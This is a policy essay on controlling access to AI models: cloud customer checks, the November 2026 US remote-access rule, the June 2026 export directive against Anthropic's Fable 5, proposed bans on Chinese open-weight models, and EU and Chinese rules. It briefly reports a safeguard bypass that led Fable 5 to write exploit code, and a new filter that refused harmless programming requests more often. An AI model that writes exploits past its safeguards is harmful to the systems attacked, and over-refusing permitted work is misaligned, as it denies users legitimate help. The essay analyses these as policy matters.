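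2. The operator checks these details against documents or databases, and refuses or limits the account if they don't match.
3. It watches for a trigger, which in the proposal was a foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.
4. It reports the customer to the Commerce Department within 15 days, with details such as the estimated number of operations.
5. It keeps the records for two years after the account closes.

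The trigger determines what a check can catch. CEPA's *Curbing Code* described early signs that American officials would base AI export restrictions on computing power, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10^26 operations as its trigger. At the rate above, 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to perform that many. A trigger this high applies to companies that train the world's largest models but to practically nobody who modifies one.

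What an operator can see depends on the service it sells:

| Service | What the operator can normally see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Who pays, which chips they use and for how long, power use, amount of network traffic | The model, its training data, users' requests and the answers |
| A model the operator runs | All of the above, plus the model, the requests and the answers | Who the customer's own users are, and what they do with the answers |

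Even an operator that only rents out machines can get some idea of what a customer is doing from the pattern of use. Training usually keeps every chip close to full load for days or weeks, with heavy traffic between chips. The load on a model that serves the public rises and falls with its users' waking hours. But retraining a model to write malware produces much the same pattern as retraining it to write better contracts.

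Encryption further limits what an operator can see. Customers routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic, and some newer chips can also stop the operator's engineers from reading data in memory while it is being processed. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. The operator still knows who is paying and how many chips they use.

Some researchers would rather check users than content, because content is hard to judge. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which is about AI tools for designing biological molecules, argues that filters catch known pathogens but miss new designs, and that it is more practical to ask whether the user can be trusted. The same reasoning applies to rented chips, because the operator often can't see what customers run on them. However, verifying a customer's name reveals little about their intentions, and a criminal may use someone else's name.

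Resellers weaken the check further. A data centre might rent chips to a cloud company, which sells access to a model to a start-up that has its own customers. In that case, the data centre may have verified only the cloud company.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Since November 2023, the restrictions have also covered companies outside China that have a Chinese parent, as its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains.

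BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator without one.

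The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already begun to close this gap through conditions on individual sales. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires recipients of certain chips bound for China to use "rigorous" customer checks that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went much further that November. As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment.

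The rule tells data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, Iran and North Korea. The rule requires a licence in three situations:

- A seller knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places.
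- A data centre that already has the chips starts providing that much computing to such companies.
- A seller wants to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American-owned buyers are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

BIS decides on data-centre licences case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, don't need one.

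Suppose a start-up in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 chips from a data centre in Malaysia. An ordinary identity check would approve the start-up, because its director has a valid passport and its card payment clears. But a holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the start-up, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. Under the new rule, the operator has to trace the ownership to Shenzhen and then get a licence or turn the start-up away.

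Export rules also make it risky for the operator not to check. They define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. California's hosting law has no such definition.

### Start dates and a mistaken press account

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 or 16 November 2026 | BIS announces the rule |
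| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end for data centres that were already serving the affected companies |

The uncertainty about the announcement is trivial. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), has the earlier date, while lawyers give the later one. (The odd title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.)

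Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported for CyberScoop that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences, but the rule gives the 90 days to data centres that were already supplying significant computing to the affected companies. Johnson also reported that the new restrictions covered data centres in countries under arms embargoes, whereas the rule covers data centres "wherever located". A seller that relied on the article might break the rule by shipping chips to Malaysia in December without a licence, believing it had until February to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a grace period for sellers, but it lasts 30 days and applies only to qualifying shipments already on their way.

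### How much computing is "significant"?

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. Each chip's score is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used older chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

A customer just below the threshold, with 760 chips, could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over a year, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The same chips could also run about 30 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 24 chips per copy.

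The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's job over several connected buildings. How the rule treats a company that rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators is less clear. That would be an awkward way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many separate copies of a model.

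At $2 an hour, a customer at the threshold pays about $13 million a year. An operator can afford to investigate a customer that valuable, and probably has few of them. It also has a strong reason to comply, because a data centre that ignores the rule could face restrictions on future chip exports. This duty is one of the more enforceable by the standards set out at the start, although BIS, working from Washington, will have trouble detecting a well-hidden owner.

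But the rule is a poor tool against misuse of models that are already public. It could slow the Chinese developers that train many of the leading open-weight models, by making it harder for them to rent American chips, but it doesn't require them to test what they release. It also doesn't cover a criminal in Europe who rents 24 chips to run a stripped model.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

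Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had tried to control access to a model itself. Anthropic released two closed models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to selected partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Three days later the department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented to apply export controls to models and access to them.

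The letter took effect immediately and required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Even a passport check at sign-up might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* points out that businesses build models into internal tools and automated agents. If a New York bank had put Fable 5 into its help desk, a Canadian employee's use of it might have counted as an export to Canada, even though Anthropic would have seen only a request from the bank.

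The November rule is much easier to obey than the June letter. Operators must determine where a large corporate customer has its headquarters, which they can research over several weeks, and existing suppliers have 90 days to comply. The letter required Anthropic to determine the nationality of every individual user and gave it no time to do so.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them succeeded, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, from a family of open-weight models. Anthropic had a reason to play down the danger, since it wanted its product back on sale. But if its tests were sound, the directive took a closed model away from everyone while a rival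 that could complete the same task remained available.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Fortune). The permission also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

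By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 four days after the letter, which supports this argument. But the government also got the new filter and Anthropic's promises in return for backing down, so the availability of rivals may not fully explain the reversal.

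The directive did at least take effect within hours, as no such order could have done with an open-weight model.

### Published weights and hosted models in export law

American export rules do not cover software that is already publicly available. A developer can therefore put weights on Hugging Face without an export licence, and people in almost any country can download them.

The government kept this approach even when it tried to control weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, created a control called 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models. It excluded published weights and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, closed models weaker than the best open ones. Each stronger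 open release would therefore have removed some closed models from the control. The government never enforced 4E091, and the November 2026 rule deleted it.

Reddie says open weights get special treatment because nobody can contain them after publication. That is a sensible reason not to chase copies, but it has an odd result. Under the theory behind the June letter, an American company might need a licence to let a foreigner query its model, but not to publish the model's weights.

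That theory is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

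The government's best reply is that foreign rivals could use Fable's answers for distillation. But the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the broader case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of product, with both civilian and military uses, that they exist for. That explains why Congress might want to control hosted models, but it doesn't show that the present rules do. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never settle the question.

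| What a foreign customer gets | Position under US export rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published weights | No licence needed |
| Unpublished weights | No standing category since the end of 4E091, but BIS can send a company a letter |
| Answers from a hosted model | Disputed |
| Advanced chips | Licence needed for many countries and buyers |
| Rented chips | Licence needed above the threshold for companies from China and the other listed places |

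Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints. A good chokepoint is something people need that only a few identifiable companies can supply. Advanced chips and large blocks of rented computing fit this description well, but downloads fit it badly because anyone with the file can supply another copy.

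According to an article in Just Security, controls on downloads would also force developers to run customer checks on everyone who wanted the weights, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Checks by cloud operators avoid most of this problem because anyone can still download and study the model, and only those who need a great deal of computing power have to identify themselves.

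The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that the debate overstates the long-term importance of hardware and neglects cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. The November rule combines the two approaches by using chip controls to make operators check identities.

### Laptops, foreign operators and falling costs

Customer checks don't cover models that run on ordinary computers, because no operator is involved. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop. At half a byte per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. Small models are weaker than the largest ones, but if they keep improving, they will eventually have some of the capabilities that make today's largest models worrying.

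The American rule also depends on operators wanting American technology. A data centre in Malaysia obeys BIS because it wants more Nvidia chips, but an operator in China that uses Chinese chips has much less reason to. Someone who fails a check in one country can easily move a downloaded model to an operator in a country without such a rule, where it will run equally well. Governments could agree on common checks, but criminals would probably turn to operators in the countries that did not join.

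Any fixed threshold will weaken as training becomes more efficient. If a training job needs 4,000 H100 chips today and the computing required for the same result halves every year, the job would need only 500 chips after three years, which is below the November threshold. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have worked particularly hard on models that need less computing. BIS could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more customers who are doing nothing unusual.

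### Do customer checks amount to surveillance?

A customer check creates a file on each person who rents a powerful computer, and the government can request it. Reddie warns that access rules require companies to monitor users, evaluate their intentions and intervene, turning the companies into "de facto gatekeepers". A researcher who studies a government's censorship may not want a cloud company to know who she is, and the company's records may leak. An operator that fears a penalty may also refuse everyone from certain countries, because turning customers away costs less than investigating them.

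Supporters of checks can reply that banks already check their customers. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect the privacy of the records a bank kept on its customers. But American financial firms file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, far more than investigators can follow up, and most of the people reported have probably done nothing wrong.

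A stronger reply is that checks can be narrow. An operator can verify a customer's identity without reading the customer's work, and a law can exempt small customers and require a court order before officials see any content. A customer who spends $13 million a year on chips is almost certainly a company, and a company that size already has to tell its bank and the tax authorities who owns it.

This reply works for the November rule because its threshold is so high, but it would not work for a rule meant to catch someone who strips a model's refusals in a few minutes. To find them, operators would have to identify every student who rented a chip for an afternoon and inspect what they were running, and they would still miss anyone who used encrypted memory. For individual users, it makes more sense to put duties on operators that run models for customers. Those operators already process the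 requests, so they can filter out dangerous ones automatically without checking anyone's identity.

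## Models and developers in other countries

A cloud operator in Virginia can filter the requests it processes for a Chinese model, but it had no say in how the developer trained or tested that model. Hedlin noted in September 2026 that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. People and companies around the world host, modify and use them.

Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model and uploads it to the American platform Hugging Face. A programmer in Brazil removes the safeguards, an operator in Finland runs the altered version, and someone in Romania uses it to attack a hospital in Ohio. The American authorities can put pressure on Hugging Face and ask Romania to help find the attacker. But they have little power over the company in Beijing, the only party that could have tested the model before anyone else had it. The Chinese government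 has that power but may have less reason to use it, because the patients aren't its citizens.

When a model's developer is in another country, a government can restrict what people on its own territory do with the model, or it can try to get the developer or the developer's government to cooperate.

### What would a ban prohibit?

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. That depends on what the ban makes illegal:

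| What the ban forbids | Who has to obey | How officials could find a breach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | Everyone | Platform records, if users don't hide their location | Researchers can't study the models |
| Hosting | Platforms and cloud operators | Public catalogues | Higher prices and fewer suppliers |
| Commercial use | Every business | Audits and tip-offs | Companies have to rebuild working products |
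| Government purchase | Agencies and their contractors | Contract terms and audits | Agencies lose some cheap options |

A ban on downloads would be the hardest to enforce. A compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B takes about 18 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. The internet provider sees only an encrypted transfer the size of a few films. Hugging Face could block American addresses, but users could route their traffic through Canada or copy the file from a friend.

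A download ban might also be unconstitutional. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights count as speech, Americans could argue that they have the same right to receive them.

A hosting ban is much easier to enforce, because an official can check a cloud company's catalogue to see which models it offers. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. To help enforce a ban, the government could demand to see those agreements or forbid them. The ban would matter most for very large models, since few customers own enough chips to run one. A business that wanted a small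 model would run it on its own machines, which Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes as already part of the appeal of Chinese models for American companies.

A ban on commercial use would cover those machines too, but officials would have trouble finding out which models they run, because a free download leaves no invoice. Outsiders noticed Cursor's uncredited use of Kimi K2.5, but they might have missed a tool that the company used only internally.

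The ban would also have to define "Chinese model." The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. A company could evade a ban on only the original weights by retraining them on 50 examples and renaming the result. But if the ban covered every derivative, a business could break the law by using a model whose origins nobody had recorded. The EU's test for modifiers would not help, because its threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original model, and nearly every derivative would fall below that and still count as Chinese.

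A ban on government purchases is the most practical of the four. Agencies already put security conditions in their contracts and audit their suppliers, and a supplier that lies can lose the contract. Just Security describes a precedent in which voluntary US guidance on protecting sensitive information later became a condition of defence contracts. But the article warns that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, and the start-up would have been free to use any model to write it.

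### Which harms would a ban prevent?

Bans on hosting and government purchases would mostly protect people from the models they use themselves, and there is some evidence that they need this protection. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Running the model on an American server wouldn't prevent these flaws.

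None of the four bans would do much about a ransomware gang in another country. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that gun bans have improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison works fairly well for a model that needs 24 data-centre chips, because a criminal has to get the chips from someone, but badly for a model that fits on a laptop, because anyone who has the model can copy it for free.

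Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every capable model, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before it can enter the US market. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, and it would give Moonshot a reason to submit to testing. But if an open-weight model failed, the government would still have to keep it off the market, with the same limited means it would have for enforcing a ban.

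### What American officials proposed and adopted

The Trump administration considered four measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- The Commerce Department would put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish a warning about Chinese AI companies.
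- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese models.

The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off because officials were wary of raising tensions. Kimi K3 and staff changes in the White House revived the effort in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Officials then floated other measures, including a national emergency declaration, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, disclosure requirements and warning letters from financial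 regulators.

Some of these powers are poorly suited to open weights. The Entity List controls what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a model sends almost nothing. Axios reported that listing a company would effectively cut off American access to its models, but Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, and Hugging Face still used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July 2026.

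Another weakness of a national emergency declaration is that the law that allows it, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, excludes "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exclusion in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Moonshot's American customers would surely argue that a file of weights is informational material too.

The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers look more promising. The department used them in June 2024 to ban the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to ban a whole category, the connected-car technology of companies under Chinese or Russian control. A ban on named developers would be simpler to write, but with a category rule, officials could use test results to decide which models and uses to cover. Either could stop American companies from hosting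 a model, which is the part of a ban that officials can enforce.

By early December 2026, the government appears to have adopted none of the proposals aimed at the models themselves. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models includes a clause saying it should not be read as restricting open models after release. The government did adopt the November rule on remote access to American chips, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) also covered.

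Hedlin would rather compete with Chinese models than ban them. Under his proposal, the government would commit to paying American developers for open-weight models, on delivery, if the models met standards for performance and safety. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. The plan would give the government a say in safety before release, which a ban on foreign models could not. It would also give criminals access to more capable models, so its value depends on how strict the safety standards are.

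### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission counts offering a model for download from a public repository as placing it on the market, so a company in Hangzhou can have duties under the Act without selling anything in Europe.

Under Article 54 of the Act, a provider outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The regulator therefore has a contact in the EU who holds the documentation, although any fine falls on the provider.

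Foreign providers of open-source models don't need a representative in Europe unless the model has systemic risk, so the AI Office may have nobody there to ask for the documents these providers must still provide. Providers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative, but they could fail to do so.

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that the EU has no leverage in such cases. Foreign companies usually obey EU law because they want to sell to Europeans, whereas a developer that gives its model away loses no revenue if Europeans stop using it. He compares these developers to the American company Clearview AI, which has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five European regulators. DeepSeek is a closer example. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the company in January 2025, it replied that it didn't operate in Italy and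 that EU law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights.

Cerqueira Da Costa goes too far in putting Alibaba's Qwen models entirely beyond the EU's reach. Alibaba rents out computing power from data centres in Frankfurt and owns AliExpress, a shopping site with many millions of European customers, so it has plenty to lose from a dispute with the Commission. DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less to lose. For now, the EU's power over a Chinese developer therefore depends mostly on what else the company sells.

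Some developers exclude Europe from their licences. Tencent's Hunyuan licence doesn't apply in the EU, and Meta has withheld the licence for some of its Llama models from European companies. Cerqueira Da Costa attributes Meta's decision to a ban under data protection law, but Meta withheld the models by choice and blamed unpredictable regulation. Europeans can still easily download these models. The Commission says that if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, whoever builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. EU regulators can enforce the duty against that company, but it would have to summarise training data it had never seen.

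### How many Chinese models disclose their training data?

Cerqueira Da Costa also reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences and 88% are available in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. These figures shouldn't carry much weight because he gives no source for them, so it is unclear which models he included or how much detail counted as basic information.

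Even if the figures are right, they don't support his conclusion. He treats the missing data as a failure to meet the Act's definition of open source, but the training-data summary is a separate duty that also applies to closed models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some of the 88% may not be breaking any rule yet. The problem isn't especially Chinese either, since few models on Hugging Face list their training datasets.

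### China's debate over open weights

The Chinese government could regulate Chinese developers in ways the US and EU can't, because the developers, their staff and the unreleased weights are all in China. Before offering a model to the Chinese public, a company must already submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the country's content rules. This requirement covers public services within China, so a company that only published weights abroad would seem to fall outside it.

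In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the Chinese government wants both openness and security and hasn't decided how to balance them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness", and some observers concluded that China had settled on open weights whatever the risk. Webster points out that Xi's next theme was risk awareness and ensuring "security and controllability", and that Chinese law already directs the state to give equal emphasis to development and security. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed.

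Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to restrictions. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organise a protest would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. He also reasons that officials must have found the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since they could have stopped them. But officials may not have examined each model closely before its release.

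China has practical reasons to tolerate some risk from open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open weights help make up for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Chinese developers also have too few chips to serve every customer while training their next models, and users who download the weights supply their own chips.

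In July, however, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to an article by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to worries about the models' hacking abilities. Cheung and Wang expect three tiers, with free release for basic models, a security review for advanced ones, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

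### The draft export catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they would restrict or prohibit. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry called the list routine and not directed at any country.

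China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. The vulnerability entry could be very broad, since any model that is good at fixing code is also good at finding its flaws. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the highest-ranked models as the main targets.

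The draft covers deploying such models overseas but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The United States does nearly the reverse. It does not restrict published weights, but in June it restricted access to Anthropic's hosted models. If China's final list treats publishing weights as an export, a company like Moonshot will have a good reason to keep its best model private and sell access to it.

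The draft hasn't stopped releases so far. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that some exports have required advance registration since 16 October, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days later. If the ministries restrict publication, they can enforce the restriction better than any foreign government could, because they can act while the developer still holds the only copy. But they would be protecting China's interests, so they might allow the release of a model that threatened only foreign hospitals.

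China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version dates from September 2026, is guidance without penalties of its own. Any recommendations it makes to open-source communities become duties only if a regulator puts them into a law or a mandatory standard. The second version, from 2025, already warned that flaws in an open base model spread to the models built on it.

### The Paris Call and the APEC statement

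Governments have also tried joint declarations. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text has no deadlines, sanctions or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

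If a signatory published a model without outside tests, it could claim that tests weren't appropriate, and nobody would have the authority to overrule it. A deadline alone wouldn't have helped much. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Zhipu appears to have missed that deadline and faced no penalty.

The promise to share alerts is more useful, because an open-weight developer may first learn of an attack from a company like Microsoft, whose customers were the victims. But most of the leading open-weight developers are in China, and an alert system helps less if they aren't part of it.

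China and the United States were among the 21 Asia-Pacific economies that signed an APEC statement in Chengdu in July 2026. The statement supports open-source models with "strong security assurance" (The News International, *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*, 2026). That phrase is vague enough for both governments to accept, and APEC works through voluntary commitments.

A more specific agreement is conceivable, and open weights would make parts of it easier to check. If China promised that its developers wouldn't publish models above a certain score on a hacking test, American officials could download each new model and run the test themselves, as they already do. They couldn't check a closed Chinese model that way. Hedlin adds that the two countries could agree more easily if both had leading open-weight models, because they would be accepting the same limits. Otherwise,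 an American proposal might look like an attempt to hold back China's industry.

### Countries that build on other people's models

For many countries, the main worry is losing access to advanced AI. *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (闫, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, describes a chatbot that helps students in Southeast Asia learn about AI. The chatbot runs on SEA-LION, a family of models that AI Singapore develops for the region's languages. AI Singapore built the flagship model by adapting Alibaba's Qwen, which cost far less than training a comparable model from scratch would have.

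The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 strengthened the case for open weights because it cut off foreign customers who had done nothing wrong. Lawfare reported that Z.AI advertised GLM-5.2 as free of borders and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model based on Qwen. The article presents these releases as responses to the order, but Rio must have started earlier, because a city can't build a model in a few days. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order treated allies as adversaries and will push them to seek independence from American technology.

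This argument for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own technology without another government's permission, is strong for a downloaded copy. No order from Washington or Beijing can switch off a model on a server in Jakarta. But at the current pace of development, a model that nobody updates will fall well behind within a year. If China's final export list stops the release of the country's best weights, countries that rely on Qwen will have to find another supplier. AI Singapore could probably switch, since it built earlier SEA-LION models on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, but it would have to repeat much of its training work.

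Users who adopt a developer's weights also take on the developer's choices. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. A ministry that built a school tutor on the model could correct the errors it noticed, but it would need staff who knew how to look for them. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly argues that European countries will get the benefits of open models only if they also invest in safety.

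A foreign ban could hurt these countries even if it didn't name them. If the United States banned commercial use of Qwen and its derivatives, an American company that used a Qwen-based version of SEA-LION to serve customers in Bangkok would have to stop. AI Singapore would lose some of its users because of a dispute between two other governments. A rule based on test results would at least let AI Singapore show that its own version was safe.

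## How governments and companies can share the work

When a rule depends on test results, neither governments nor companies can do the testing well alone. Before release, only the developer has the weights and the staff who can retrain the model within days. But it can't make a rival run the same tests, and it usually can't see classified reports on who is planning attacks. A government can require the tests by law and read those reports, but it often gets a model's weights on the same day as everyone else.

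In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that governments lack technical expertise and companies lack democratic legitimacy. A developer that decides how much risk is acceptable is deciding for people who never chose it and may not be its customers. They therefore favour co-regulation, in which law sets the duty and private bodies write standards or check compliance under public supervision. One of their examples is FINRA, a private organisation that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

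The comparison is imperfect because a brokerage that FINRA expels generally can't do business with the public, but a developer can upload a model without belonging to any industry body.

### Testing by the American and British institutes

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the centre has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for national security risks, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, before they are released.

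The voluntary early-access programme under Executive Order 14409 uses classified cyber tests, which officials had 60 days to design. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Secrecy has the advantage that developers can't tune a model to pass the tests, but outside researchers can't check them either. The rest of the framework was still secret in September, although officials had finished it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

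Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government can test the model without the developer's cooperation. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, so Z.AI could not watch the tests or substitute a better-behaved version. Z.AI had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a well-known public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On a private test that CAISI had written, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. The wider gap on the private test suggests that the public test overstated GLM-5.2's relative ability, which a company's own announcement would not have revealed.

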